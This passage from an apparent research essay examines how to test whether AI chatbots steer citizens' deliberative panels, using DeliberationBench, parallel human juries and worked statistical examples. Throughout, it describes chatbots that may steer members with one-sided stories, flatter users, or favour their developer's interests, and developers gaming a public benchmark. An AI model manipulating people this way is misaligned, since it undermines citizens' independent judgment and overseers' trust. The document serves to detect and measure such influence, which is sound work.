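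Sandwiching is harder to apply to questions of value. A commenter on Cotra's proposal observed that people largely agree on how to judge medical advice, but that building an AI that does good things involves deeper disputes about the standards. Another commenter compared the problem to that of a business owner who knows what she wants from a contract but doesn't know the law, so she relies on a lawyer who doesn't know exactly what she wants. The ideal expert would be a business owner who was also a lawyer.

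For a panel on assisted dying, that expert would need to understand the medicine and the law and also share the members' values, which differ from member to member. The city could still use sandwiching for the factual part of the question. It could test what members of each panel believe about the law, compare their answers with lawyers' answers, and report the results separately from the vote. If the chatbot panel understood the law better, the chatbot had at least informed its members.

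### Changing the model and keeping the task

In *Seeking Information with RAG-Assistants* (2026), Froma, Kouwenhoven and colleagues gave people the same task but models of different strengths. The 112 participants answered nine questions about a flight manual of more than 400 pages. All of them could read the manual directly or ask an assistant, which found relevant passages and had a language model write an answer from them. The researchers randomly assigned each person a model with 3, 8 or 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and did not tell participants which one they had.

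At every size, people with the assistant answered more accurately than the assistant did alone when given each question once. Participants' ratings of usability and satisfaction differed little between the three models. If the same is true in an assembly, an organiser won't be able to tell from members' satisfaction whether their adviser was strong or weak.

The experiment had no unassisted group, and looking up facts about aircraft is very different from deciding what to value. None of the three models was close to the strongest available in 2026. A similar experiment on a moral question would need one group with a current leading model, one with a much weaker model and one with no model.

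### The weaker model as a baseline

An organiser might prefer a weaker model to no AI at all. People who use chatbots every day may find an unassisted panel artificial, and a weak model would still let them look things up. Doctors and lawyers could check its answers on assisted dying with some confidence, whereas a much stronger model might make a flawed argument that persuaded even them. Research on scalable oversight has a similar idea. In the usual setup, as Recchia and colleagues describe it, a weak but trustworthy judge, either a person or a trusted model, evaluates a more powerful system.

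But a weaker model is easier to check only for someone who knows the subject. GPT-4 is a weak model by the standards of 2026, and people without training in law or surgery often missed its mistakes even after 20 minutes of research. Members of an assembly are in much the same position. A weak model's mistakes can also make the comparison between panels misleading. If it misstates the safeguards in a proposed law and the strong model describes them correctly, the two panels may vote differently because of that error.

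The most serious objection to using a weaker-model group as the baseline is that both models may have the same bias. Developers often train their models on much of the same text, and sometimes train small models on the output of larger ones. If 54% of a weak-model panel and 56% of a strong-model panel support a new law, the organiser may conclude that the strong model had little influence. But if only 44% of an unassisted panel would have supported it, both models moved opinion by at least ten points, while comparing the two assisted panels shows a difference of only two.

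Choosing a weak model from another developer, or one with older training data, might reduce the overlap, but it would make the comparison harder to interpret because the models would differ in origin as well as ability. Froma and colleagues instead took all three of their models from Meta's Llama 3 family, with training data that ended in December 2023, so that differences between arms would reflect size and little else. That is sensible for measuring the effect of ability, but it makes shared biases more likely.

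A weaker-model arm is therefore most useful alongside an unassisted one. If support were 44% without AI, 45% with the weak model and 56% with the strong one, the organiser could look for something only the strong model did, such as making a particular argument well. If support were 44%, 54% and 56%, she should look for something both models did, which might be repeating a bias they had both learned or stating a fact about the law that belonged in everyone's briefing.

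## Testing AI influence against past human deliberations

Organisers who can't afford an unassisted panel may be able to use a past human deliberation as their baseline. Some deliberations recorded participants' opinions before and after. Researchers can ask people the same questions before and after a conversation with a chatbot, and check whether their opinions change as the original participants' did.

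The main example is *DeliberationBench*, by Luke Hewitt, Maximilian Kroner Dale and Paul de Font-Reaulx, which uses past deliberative polls. Their standard, which they explain in *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, is that an AI's influence on someone should resemble that of taking part in a deliberative poll on the same topic. They don't claim to know which policies people should support. People who disagree about tax can still agree that hearing balanced evidence and talking to opponents is a fair way to change one's mind about it.

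The standard depends on the stated assumption that opinions in these polls change mainly because of new information, reflection and discussion. Someone who thinks participants mostly follow the most confident speaker has little reason to accept the standard.

### Sixty-five proposals and six chatbots

The stored results come from four polls run by Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab.

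| Year | Deliberative poll | US participants | Subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | America in One Room | 523 | Taxes and benefits |
| 2021 | America in One Room: Climate and Energy | 962 | Emission targets and energy sources |
| 2022 | America in One Room: Democratic Reform | 582 | Ranked-choice voting and rules for casting a vote |
| 2023 | Meta Community Forum | 393 | How AI chatbots should behave |

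Together they supply 65 proposals on 12 topics, from a wealth tax to whether chatbots should refuse romantic relationships with users. Just over half the proposals concern chatbots.

For the new experiment, the researchers recruited 4,088 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each person rated the proposals on one topic from 0 to 10. Three-quarters then discussed that topic with one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. The other quarter, the control group, talked to a chatbot about travel. In the policy conversations, the chatbots' only standing instruction was to keep their name and maker secret, and no chatbot was told to persuade anyone. These conversations lasted ten minutes on average. Afterwards, people rated the proposals again.

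About 44% said the conversation had changed their views. The researchers then calculated the average shift on each proposal and compared it with the average shift in the original poll. The two sets of shifts were positively associated, with p = 0.02 for the three America in One Room polls and p = 0.01 for the Meta forum. A p value of 0.02 means an association at least this strong would appear about one time in fifty if the two sets of shifts were unrelated. The travel group showed no detectable association (p = 0.46 and p = 0.26).

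The travel group makes it unlikely that merely using a chatbot produced the match. The researchers also conclude that independent thought about the issue did not produce it. The evidence for this is weaker, because the travel group spent ten minutes discussing holidays instead of thinking about the estate tax. A group that reflected with written questions, as in the experiment by Li and colleagues, would have tested this directly.

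The six models had very similar effects on opinions. In twelve tests, one for each topic, they differed significantly only on emission targets (p = 0.01), and twelve tests would produce at least one such result by chance about 11% of the time. But only about 43 people discussed each topic with each model, so the experiment could have missed modest differences. Participants found DeepSeek's model accurate, compelling and enjoyable, and rated GPT-5 lower than the other models on most of these qualities, though GPT-5 changed opinions in much the same way.

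Kroner Dale and colleagues find the similarity encouraging. It reassures anyone who fears that one company's chatbot has an unusual political effect, but the comparison with the polls is a better guide to any influence all six share.

### What matching shifts can show

A p value shows how surprising an association would be by chance, not how strong it is. *DeliberationBench* plots the strength of the correlations but gives no figures for them in its text. The researchers also say that random error in both datasets probably makes the measured correlations too low.

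Some of that error comes from the size of the old polls. Suppose people's individual changes of opinion on a proposal vary by about 2.5 points. With 393 participants, the average change then has a margin of error of about a quarter of a point, so a recorded shift of 0.2 could easily be due to chance. A standard formula gives the effect on the correlation:

measured correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first set × reliability of the second set)

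Reliability here is the share of the variation between proposals that is real rather than random error. If the true correlation is 0.8 and the two measures have reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, researchers will measure a correlation of about 0.51.

Even a perfect correlation can hide a large difference, as this invented example shows:

| Proposal | Shift in the poll | Shift with chatbot A | Shift with chatbot B |
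|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth tax | +1.0 | +0.5 | +2.0 |
| Ranked-choice voting | +0.5 | +0.25 | +1.5 |
| More wind power | 0.0 | 0.0 | +1.0 |
| Voting by mail | −0.5 | −0.25 | +0.5 |

Both chatbots' shifts have a correlation of 1 with the poll's. Chatbot A moves people in the same direction as the poll, but half as far. Chatbot B adds one point of support to the poll's shift on every proposal, so it moves people towards voting by mail, although deliberation had moved them away from it. Correlation measures whether shifts rise and fall together across proposals, so it misses any push that is equal on all of them. Researchers would detect chatbot B's extra push by also comparing the sizes of the shifts.

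A deliberation and a chatbot could also produce similar shifts just by making people less sure of their opinions. If people start out rating a proposal 9 out of 10 on average, anything that unsettles their opinions will probably lower the average, because there is hardly any room above it. A proposal that starts at 2 will tend to rise for the same reason. The travel conversation wouldn't reveal this effect, since it gave nobody a reason to doubt their views on tax. Comparing only proposals that began with similar levels of support would help.

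A shift in a similar direction also doesn't show that the process was similar. In the assisted-dying case, a chatbot might raise average support for a new law by inventing a statistic, while a deliberative poll raised it by the same amount through honest testimony. Kroner Dale and colleagues acknowledge that a model could move people in the right direction with faulty arguments or by presenting only one side. They want developers to use their test alongside others that check whether a model spreads true beliefs and represents different viewpoints fairly.

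The researchers regard a correlation near zero, and especially a negative one, as a reason for concern, but they don't treat a correlation of 1 as the goal. This is sensible, because the chatbot may sometimes do better than the poll. If the 2021 briefing left out an important fact about nuclear power and a chatbot supplies it, opinion may move the opposite way for a good reason. The researchers recommend investigating large differences one at a time and being most suspicious of those that would benefit the company that made the model.

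### Similar averages, different spreads

Averages also don't show who changed their mind. Suppose five people rate a proposal 3 and five rate it 7, for an average of 5. If the opponents move to 4 in a deliberation, the average rises to 5.5. It also rises to 5.5 if the supporters instead move to 8 after talking to a chatbot. But the gap between the two sides shrinks from four points to three in the first case and grows to five in the second.

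Something like this may have happened in *DeliberationBench*. The researchers measured the spread of opinion with the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance from the average. The spread rose by 0.11 points on the political questions and 0.10 on the chatbot questions, whereas it had fallen by 0.13 in the original polls. The rise after the conversations was statistically significant, but the difference from the travel group was not (p = 0.07), so it isn't clear that discussing the policies caused the rise.

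The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican had narrowed by 0.31 points in the polls (p = 0.02). After the AI conversations, it did not change detectably (0.03 points wider, p = 0.71). The researchers did not preregister this analysis, so it deserves a little less confidence than the main result.

They suggest that the chatbots may have told users what they wanted to hear, but say their data can't confirm this. A simpler possible explanation is that people in a deliberative poll sit with opponents who have their own reasons and experiences, while someone alone with a chatbot meets none. Even a chatbot that never flattered anyone might therefore not narrow the gap between the parties.

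Measures of spread can also miss changes in who agrees with whom. Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Polarization* that researchers should check whether deliberation causes such changes. Suppose three people rate a proposal 2, 5 and 8. If each goes up by one point, they end at 3, 6 and 9. If they instead end at 9, 6 and 3, the average and spread are the same, but the strongest opponent has become the strongest supporter. Goyal and colleagues measure this reordering with Kendall's rank correlation, which compares the order of every pair of people before and after deliberation. It equals 1 if every pair keeps its order and −1 if every pair reverses it.

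Calculating it requires each person's answers before and after, which a published average doesn't include. Similarly, Hewitt and his co-authors could compare only Democrats with Republicans in the America in One Room polls, because nobody had published results for other subgroups. Researchers who use a stored baseline are limited to the data its organisers chose to keep and share.

### Whether models can stand in for people

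Repeating the human experiment for every new model would take a lot of money and many volunteers, so Kroner Dale and colleagues plan to simulate users with software, check the simulation against human data, and recruit people only when the simulation flags something unusual. How well this works will depend partly on how closely AI models resemble the people they replace.

*The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) describes a 2025 study by Kreia Umbelino and Veri that compared 54 language models with 526 human responses from 24 deliberations. Each model completed the surveys that the human participants had answered after deliberating. The study tested how models reason about an issue, not whether they influence anyone.

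It used the Deliberative Reason Index, which political scientists developed for citizens' assemblies. Participants rate a list of considerations, such as "doctors can't reliably predict how long a patient will live", and rank a few policies. For each pair of participants, researchers calculate how similar their ratings are and how similar their rankings are, both as correlations. The index is then:

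index = 1 − 2 × (average difference between the two correlations, ignoring its sign)

A group can score highly on the index without agreeing on a conclusion, because the index measures how closely members' agreement about policy matches their agreement about the reasons. Suppose two members of a panel on assisted dying have a correlation of 0.6 between their ratings of the reasons and 0.5 between their policy rankings, a difference of 0.1. Another pair disagree about nearly everything, with correlations of −0.4 and −0.5, but their difference is also 0.1, so both pairs score well. A pair with correlations of 0.7 and −0.2 would lower the index sharply, because they share most of their reasons but want different laws.

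People averaged 0.34 and the models 0.18, and people scored higher in 19 of the 24 cases. But people consistently did better than only 23 of the 54 models and were about level with the rest. Part of the gap may reflect the deliberation rather than a difference in reasoning ability, because the human participants had just deliberated and the models had no access to what anyone said. Stronger models are now available, though newer models and those designed to reason at length did not reliably do better in the study.

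Flechtner also reports simulations in which groups of five AI agents discussed topics from 12 real assemblies. Their discussions were about as respectful and well argued as human ones, scoring 2.94 against 2.98 on a scale from 0 to 4. But the index rose by only about 0.03 for the agents, compared with 0.10 for people. The agents' answers started out about a third as far apart as people's and moved slightly further apart during discussion, while people's moved closer together.

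In a small follow-up, agents received profiles based on the views of real assembly members. With these profiles, they started out further apart than people do, but the index still didn't rise. They came to agree more about the considerations but not about the policies.

Flechtner acknowledges that the index has limits. It measures a pattern in the answers, which a model could produce without weighing anyone's reasons, and a model with a low score might still be an excellent source of facts for a human panel. These results also don't show that the planned simulation will fail, because simulating one person's reaction to a chatbot is a different task from deliberating in a group. They do suggest checking the spread of opinion first, since the chatbots and the polls seemed to differ most there. If simulated users are too alike, the simulation could get that spread wrong even while reproducing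 average shifts fairly well.

### Stored and fresh baselines

Completed polls have an advantage over future ones because chatbots released later can't influence answers people have already given. The 2019 and 2021 polls finished before ChatGPT was released in November 2022, so their participants had almost certainly never asked a modern chatbot about tax or nuclear power. The 2023 forum, which was about chatbots, took place after that release.

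But an early date doesn't guarantee that a poll was unassisted. In *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues discuss whether automated deliberation could spread the benefits of these events to more of the public. A poll with an automated moderator has had help from an AI mediator, even if its members never consulted an AI adviser. Anyone using an old poll as an unassisted baseline should check how its organisers ran the discussions.

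Stored baselines also go out of date. The researchers left out immigration and many other issues because the relevant facts had changed since the last poll, and they expect many of the 65 proposals to need new data soon. For example, one proposal describes the estate tax as applying to fortunes of at least $11 million, a threshold that rises with inflation.

Comparing shifts in opinion rather than opinions themselves helps a little, because it allows for a change in where people start. But the shifts can also become outdated. Suppose that participants in a 2021 poll learned that a new type of reactor produces less waste, and support for nuclear power rose by a point. If most people know this by 2027, a chatbot that explains it perfectly will change hardly anyone's mind. Its effect would appear to diverge from the poll's only because the public already knew about the reactor.

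Other limits would remain even if the polls were new. Someone has to choose what goes into the briefing, and the researchers accept that nobody can do this with complete neutrality. They also note that deliberative polling comes from Western liberal democracy, and that people in other traditions may have different ideas about good influence. All their data are American, so a chatbot that passed the test in Ohio might still influence people in Jakarta quite differently from how a local deliberation would.

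Because the proposals are public, a developer could also game the published benchmark by training a model to produce the recorded shifts without making its arguments any fairer. The researchers say that developers should not use the benchmark as a training target, but the test would not detect a developer who did. Keeping some results secret until after a model's release would make such training harder.

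Kroner Dale and colleagues want a continual supply of new polls, which they think is feasible with enough funding. New polls solve the problem of age, but their participants may have been discussing the same questions with chatbots for years. If a 2027 poll on nuclear power moved opinion less than the 2021 poll did, the reason could be that the facts had become familiar or that participants had already heard the arguments from chatbots.

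Organisers can narrow down the explanations by repeating some old questions in each new poll and asking participants how they use AI. If people who never use chatbots shift about as much as people did in 2021, and regular users shift much less, exposure to AI becomes a more likely explanation than age. This wouldn't prove that exposure is the cause, because people who avoid chatbots differ from regular users in other ways, perhaps including how much they already knew about reactors.

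Polls held now will also serve as baselines in the 2030s. For the same cost, a poll will be far more useful later if its organisers keep the briefing, recordings of the discussions and every participant's individual answers, and note how much each person had used AI beforehand. It would also help to include questions about issues in which AI companies have a commercial interest, because a later divergence from the baseline would most need explaining there.

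## What a disagreement between assisted and unassisted groups shows

In the assisted-dying case, 31 of the 50 people on the chatbot panel voted to change the law, compared with 22 of 50 on the unassisted panel. The gap could have several causes, including chance, different participants, a different format, better information, better reasoning, an AI that seeks agreement, and steering. Better information would be a reason to trust the chatbot panel and steering would be a reason not to, but either could produce the same vote count.

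### How far apart two human panels can end up

The other causes matter only if the gap is larger than chance would normally produce. Suppose half the public would support the new law after deliberating, and each panel is a random sample of 50. The standard error, roughly the typical size of a chance error, is √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 50), or about 7 percentage points, for one panel and about 10 points for the difference between two. Chance gaps stay within about twice the standard error 95% of the time, so a gap of less than 20 points, or ten votes, is unremarkable.

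That calculation assumes that members make up their minds separately, but they talk to each other. If each panel discusses the law in five groups of ten, members of the same group may end up with similar views. Statisticians describe this with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in opinion that lies between groups and not within them. It multiplies the variance by:

1 + (group size − 1) × intraclass correlation

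A correlation of 0.05 multiplies the variance by 1.45 and raises the standard error from 10 points to 12. Gaps under about 24 points, including the city's gap of 18, are then unremarkable.

The correlation of 0.05 is an assumption, and the right value probably depends on the format. In three randomised experiments published by Farrar and colleagues in 2009, the make-up of a discussion group did not influence its members' opinions, according to a summary by the research network J-PAL. This suggests a correlation near zero. But *Evidence of Herding and Stubbornness in Jury Deliberations* (2017) reports significant correlations between the decisions of jurors in real trials, where members are under pressure to agree. An assembly that drafts joint recommendations may resemble a jury more than a deliberative poll. With a correlation of 0.2, even a gap of 32 points would not be unusual.

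A few researchers have run parallel panels without AI, which show more directly how much unassisted groups ordinarily differ. *Investigating the Extent to Which Patients Should Control Access to Patient Records* (Tully, Bozentko and colleagues, 2018) compared two juries of 17 people from Greater Manchester. Both followed the same three-day programme and heard the same five witnesses. One jury voted 17–0 to let a health service body create linked patient records for research, and the other voted 13–4 in favour. Dividing those 34 votes at random between the two juries would put all four votes against in the same jury about one time in ten.

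Opinion also shifted differently in the two juries. At the start, four members of one jury and six members of the other would have let local authorities use the records to plan care homes. By the end, the first jury had ten supporters. The second still had six, because three members had dropped their support and three others had come to support the idea. If the first jury had used a chatbot, it would have been easy to credit the chatbot with the six extra votes.

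*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) found a larger gap between two five-day juries, one in Manchester and one in Coventry. Each jury had 18 members, and both had the same witnesses and facilitators. The jurors chose between three AI systems, ranging from a less accurate one that fully explained its decisions to a very accurate one that explained nothing. The two juries voted similarly on diagnosing strokes, allocating kidneys and criminal justice. On recruiting staff, Manchester split evenly, with six votes for each system, while 14 of the 18 jurors in Coventry chose the middle option.

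The gap on the middle option is 44 points, with no difference in the process to explain it. Chance would produce a gap at least that large on a single vote less than one time in fifty, but the probability of finding one among four votes is about one in fourteen. The two cities may also differ in some relevant way. An organiser who asks two panels twenty questions should expect a few surprising gaps, and should name the most important question in advance.

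A group can decide consistently and still disagree with other groups. In *Can Online Juries Make Consistent, Repeatable Decisions?*, Hu, Whiting and Bernstein (2021) reconvened online juries to judge similar cases, giving members new pseudonyms so that they wouldn't realise they had worked together before. The experiment involved 1,403 people, according to the legal news site JD Supra. Juries were as consistent as individuals, partly because discussion strengthened whatever majority they started with. This effect could push separate panels further apart. If one panel of 50 starts with 26 supporters and another with 24, and discussion moves four people to the larger side in each, the gap between the panels grows from two votes to ten.

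Organisers can reduce the uncertainty by recording everyone's first vote, which explains some of the variation in the last one. If it explained half, the standard error would fall from 10 points to about 7 before allowing for discussion. Organisers can also recruit more people. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.05, detecting gaps of 10 points takes about 280 people in each arm. These people should ideally be spread over several panels, because a witness who performs badly can affect everyone in the room. A city with only one panel of each kind can't tell that apart from the effect of the chatbot.

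### Telling the explanations apart

If the gap is too large or too consistent for chance, the organisers need observations that fit one explanation better than the others.

| Explanation | What may have happened | What would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | One panel drew more supporters, or a forceful member won over a group | The gap shrinks or reverses with new panels |
| Different participants | People wary of AI avoided the chatbot panel or left it | The gap was already present in the first vote, or disappears between members with similar backgrounds and attitudes to AI |
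| Different format | Chatbot users spent more time thinking alone | Giving the other panel the same time alone, with printed questions, closes the gap |
| Better information | The chatbot supplied facts that the doctors left out | A checked list of those facts moves the unassisted panel about as far |
| Better reasoning | The chatbot helped members connect the same facts to their values | The list of facts changes little, but chatbot users answer opposing arguments better |
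| Agreement-seeking | The chatbot favoured positions that most members could accept | Each group moves towards the side that led at the start |
| Steering | The chatbot chose stories for one side and statistics for the other | Groups move the same way wherever they start, and support drops when members learn how the chatbot chose its answers |

More than one of these explanations can be true at once. For example, a chatbot could raise support by six points by correcting a mistake about the law, and by another eight by telling one-sided stories. Extra arms in the experiment can measure some of these effects separately.

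#### Different participants

Comparing changes in opinion does not fully correct for differences between the groups' participants, because people can respond differently to the same evidence. Thompson, Escobar and colleagues (2021), in *The Importance of Context and the Effect of Information and Deliberation*, studied three Scottish juries on wind farms, with 47 members in all. The juries had the same facilitators and programme, but two of the five witnesses were different for the Coldstream jury. The researchers measured support for wind power on a scale from −12 to +12.

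| Jury | Local wind farms | Start | After the witnesses | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coldstream | None built or planned | +2.73 | +0.80 | +0.87 |
| Helensburgh | One at an early stage of planning | +0.43 | −6.57 | −8.21 |
| Aberfeldy | A large one operating nearby | +4.28 | +3.22 | +2.28 |

The Helensburgh jurors' scores fell by seven points on the day they heard the witnesses, while the Aberfeldy jurors' scores fell by about one. Subtracting the starting scores would leave most of the gap between the two towns. It's hard to say how much of that gap came from the planned wind farm and how much from which 14 people were on the Helensburgh jury. A city that put its chatbot panel in one district and its unassisted panel in another would have the same problem, so it should draw both panels from the whole city by lottery.

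#### Information and reasoning

Evidence from human groups is mixed on how much facts alone change minds, so a chatbot that changes minds may not do so by supplying facts. In the Scottish juries, opinions changed most on the day the witnesses spoke. But the jurors also heard arguments from advocates on both sides and asked questions that day, so it wasn't a test of facts alone.

In *The Role of Persuasion in Deliberative Opinion Change*, Westwood (2015) recorded who said what to whom in every small group at a nationally representative deliberation. Well-justified arguments that members made directly to one another consistently predicted changes of opinion. Goyal and colleagues similarly found that 116 online groups from 38 American colleges and universities tended to move towards the side that members spoke up for. The link was stronger when speakers justified their positions with examples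 or anecdotes. Saying something new made no comparable difference.

Both results are correlations, so they can't establish that justifications changed anyone's mind. They still give the city a reason to try the list of facts before concluding that the chatbot only informed people. But a justification can be vivid without being sound, and a chatbot could steer a panel with the kind of anecdote that counts as a justification in one of these studies. To test for better reasoning, judges who don't know which panel a speaker came from should therefore rate both whether the speaker gave reasons and whether those reasons support the conclusion.

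#### Agreement-seeking

Suppose each panel has ten discussion groups instead of five, and that on the chatbot panel six groups initially lean towards the new law and four lean against it. An AI that seeks agreement would tend to raise support for the law in the six groups and lower it in the four, while an AI that favours the law would raise support in all ten. The panel's total support could rise in either case, so the organisers need results for each group to tell which happened. They also need results from the unassisted groups, since discussion can strengthen a majority view without AI.

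A narrower range of opinion is weak evidence of agreement-seeking. Goyal and colleagues examined two deliberative polls, with data on 6,342 and 1,529 people. Each had a control group that answered the questionnaire twice without any briefing or discussion, and the control groups' opinions still consistently converged. On 97% of the questions in one poll and 93% in the other, the order of people along the opinion scale changed more among those who deliberated than in the control group. If a chatbot panel converges while almost everyone keeps their place in that order, members may have drifted towards the middle without reconsidering much.

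With an AI mediator, organisers can also change the rule that picks the group's statement. Tessler and colleagues note that a predecessor of the Habermas Machine was tested with several such rules, from one that counts everyone's preferences equally to one that considers only the person who objects most. If members support the law under one rule and oppose it under another, the mediator's design influences the result, whether or not its language model favours a side.

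### How much a gap should change anyone's mind

Suppose the city has ruled out chance, different participants and a different format, so either the chatbot steered the panel or it improved the panel's thinking. Before seeing the votes, officials thought there was a 20% chance of steering. They expected steering to produce a clear divergence 80% of the time, and improved thinking to produce one 60% of the time, since better-informed people often change their minds.

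Imagine 1,000 cities in the same position. In 200 of them, the chatbot steers the assisted group, and the assisted and unassisted groups diverge in 160 of those. In the other 800, the chatbot honestly improves the deliberation, and the groups diverge in 480. The groups therefore diverge in 640 cities, and the chatbot steers in 160 of those, or 25%. A divergence raises the probability of steering only from 20% to 25%, because honest help often causes one too.

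Now suppose the 640 cities run a follow-up test, and 60% of the chatbots that steer fail it, compared with 15% of the honest ones. A chatbot that steers is then four times as likely to fail, and 96 of them do, along with 72 honest ones. Failing raises the probability that a chatbot steers from 25% to 57%, and passing lowers it to about 14%, so the test is far more informative than the divergence that prompted it.

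A second test of the same strength would raise the figure from 57% to 84%, but only if its errors were independent of the first test's. Two fact-checkers who rely on the same incorrect medical report are likely to make the same mistake, so the second adds little evidence.

Officials can also make a divergence more informative by spending money to give the unassisted panel an excellent briefing and enough time. Honest AI help would then have less to add. If honest help caused a divergence only 20% of the time, and steering still caused one 80% of the time, a divergence would raise the probability of steering from 20% to 50%.

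These percentages are invented, and officials would disagree about the real ones. Someone who initially puts the chance of steering at 2% would reach about 10% after the divergence and the failed test. They may reasonably want another test before discarding the panel's vote, though a 10% chance could be enough reason to delay a decision that is hard to reverse.

### Follow-up tests

#### Exchanging reasons

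Each panel can write down its main reasons, read the other panel's, and vote again. If the unassisted panel moves from 22 votes to 29 after reading about a safeguard its doctors never mentioned, missing information probably explains much of the gap. If the chatbot panel falls from 31 to 24 after reading the disability campaigners' concerns, the chatbot may have omitted or downplayed them.

If neither panel changes its view, their members may weigh the same reasons differently. The two patient-record juries gave very similar reasons for their views on who should get access to the data, though one was clearly more cautious than the other. Those juries had no AI, so a lasting gap like this isn't by itself evidence that the AI steered the assisted panel.

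When the panels exchange their lists of reasons, the unassisted panel reads arguments that may have come from the chatbot, so it can no longer serve as a baseline. Organisers should record its vote before the exchange, and could show the reasons to only half its members. A person should also rewrite both lists in plain language, so that the chatbot's skill with words doesn't influence the unassisted panel too.

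#### Checking factual claims

Organisers can ask chatbot users which claims did most to change their minds, then have doctors and lawyers check those claims without knowing where they came from. Organisers should do the same for the unassisted panel. If three of the chatbot's ten most influential claims are false, and so are three of the human witnesses' ten, the errors are a reason to distrust both votes but don't explain the difference between them.

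The test is best at catching invented statistics and misstated laws. A chatbot that told only the truth but always presented one side first could still pass, so a pass should count as strong evidence against false information but weaker evidence against steering.

#### Disclosing the adviser's method

People would reject steering if they understood it, so organisers can test for it fairly directly by explaining what the chatbot did. Suppose they find that it used stories to argue for one side and statistics to argue for the other. They show the members several examples, provide the missing statistics and stories for each side, and hold another vote. If support drops from 31 to 23, many members seem to have relied on an influence they now reject.

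Some panellists might drop their support only because any explanation of how a chatbot works makes it sound suspicious. To allow for this, organisers could give the unassisted panel a similar explanation of how its witnesses chose their examples. If that panel loses one vote and the chatbot panel loses eight, general suspicion probably doesn't explain most of the chatbot panel's drop.

Members could also keep a view after learning how they came to hold it because they have since found other reasons for it. Those reasons may be good, or members may have looked for them only because the chatbot had already persuaded them. Waiting several weeks before the final vote might help, but a view that members keep after disclosure can still result from steering. The test is also no help against a method that nobody has noticed, since organisers can't disclose it.

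#### Asking who benefits

*DeliberationBench* warns about shifts that benefit the developer, and officials can account for this in their starting probability of steering. A chatbot company has little obvious interest in assisted dying, but it does have an interest in limiting AI companies' legal liability. If its chatbot makes a panel more favourable to such limits, officials might start at 40% instead of 20%. With the other figures unchanged, the divergence would raise this to 47%, and a failed follow-up test would raise it to 78%.

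The company's interest doesn't show that the panel is wrong, since a policy can be good for both a company and the public. Even if the company has no stake in a policy, a bias in the chatbot's training data could still steer people. Organisers can learn more by asking about several policies, some good for the company and some bad for it. If the chatbot raises support for the first kind and lowers it for the second, including where independent experts see no reason for either shift, that is much stronger evidence that it is biased towards the company.

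### When the tests themselves need AI

A critic may object that people can't run these tests alone. If 50 members each receive 100 messages from the chatbot, someone has to check 5,000 messages. At 30 seconds each, this takes about 42 hours, which one city can manage. For 1,000 panels it would take 42,000 hours, and organisers would probably hand the work to an AI. Researchers already do this with human discussions. Goyal and colleagues, for example, used a language model to code 6,232 statements. But if the checking AI shares the chatbot's biases, it may approve the messages that steered people.

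One reply is that people can check a random sample. Suppose 2% of the messages are misleading, and a human reader recognises a misleading message only a third of the time. A reader who checks 300 messages has about an 87% chance of catching at least one. Organisers can also test an AI checker by planting messages with known flaws among the real ones. If it finds 34 of 40 planted messages, they can estimate that it misses about 15%, though real flaws may be harder to spot.

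Some of the tests also need little or no AI. People can exchange reasons and vote again on paper, and a lawyer can look up what a law says. The objection is weak for these tests, but much stronger when the question is whether a subtle moral argument is fair. If the chatbot is so capable that its readers never recognise the flaw in an argument, reading more messages won't help, and they can't plant examples of a flaw they don't understand. They would know that something changed the panel's views, but not whether it was a good argument.

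### When the two panels agree

If 28 people on each panel had voted for the new law, the chatbot might have had no effect, or chance might have cancelled out quite a large one. The city couldn't tell which from two panels of 50. With a standard error of 12 points, a chatbot that raised support by 15 points would fail to produce a clear gap about three times in four.

A reliable match between the panels could still have several explanations. The chatbot may have given sound advice that led people to the same conclusions as good human deliberation would have. Both panels may have made the same mistake, for example because the doctors misinformed everyone about how often patients change their minds and the chatbot repeated the error. Or AI may have influenced the unassisted panel too, because its members had discussed assisted dying with chatbots at home.

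In the Bayesian example, agreement between the groups is mildly reassuring. They would agree in 360 of the 1,000 cities, 40 with steering and 320 with honest improvement, so agreement lowers the probability of steering from 20% to about 11%. Agreement would be less reassuring if many members of the unassisted panel already used the same chatbot, because steering would then often produce agreement too.

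The city can look for a mistake shared by both panels by changing something they had in common, such as the witnesses, or by asking experts who had no part in the briefing to check it. If a third panel with a different briefing also gives the law 28 votes, an error in the first briefing is a less likely explanation for the result. This check would not reveal a prejudice common to the whole city, which might become apparent only by comparison with a panel from somewhere else.

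Groups can also reach the same verdict when their members hold different opinions. In *3D-printed models in the courtroom*, two of four small mock juries voted guilty and two voted not guilty, although all but three jurors privately thought the defendant was guilty. In one of the juries that voted not guilty, every member believed she was guilty but thought the evidence was insufficient. In the other, three of the four members believed she was not guilty.

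Those two juries would have seemed to agree if an organiser had compared only their verdicts. In the assisted-dying case, both panels could give the law 28 votes even if the chatbot panel cared mainly about patients' freedom and the unassisted panel mainly about pain. They might then disagree sharply about a patient who wants to die but has no pain. The city should therefore compare the panels' reasons and their answers to a few specific cases before it treats the matching votes as support for the same law.

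## How AI exposure reaches panels meant to be AI-free

The organisers give the unassisted panel on assisted dying no chatbot, but AI can still influence its members. One of them might ask a chatbot about the law on the night between two sessions. Another might have made up his mind a year earlier, while using one to write to his MP. This is contamination, meaning AI influence on people whom the organisers want to deliberate without it. It can reach a panel by four routes, which run here from the one organisers can control best to the one they can control least:

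1. AI may have written the briefing or an expert's evidence. Organisers can write the briefing themselves and choose the witnesses, though they can't watch a witness prepare.
2. Members may secretly use AI during the process. Organisers can keep phones out of the room, but members go home at night.
3. Members may talk to people who use AI, such as a husband who repeats a chatbot's argument over dinner. Only isolating the members would prevent this.
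4. Members may have formed beliefs with AI before the lottery picked them. By then it is too late to prevent the influence, so organisers can only measure it or pick other people.

### AI-written evidence

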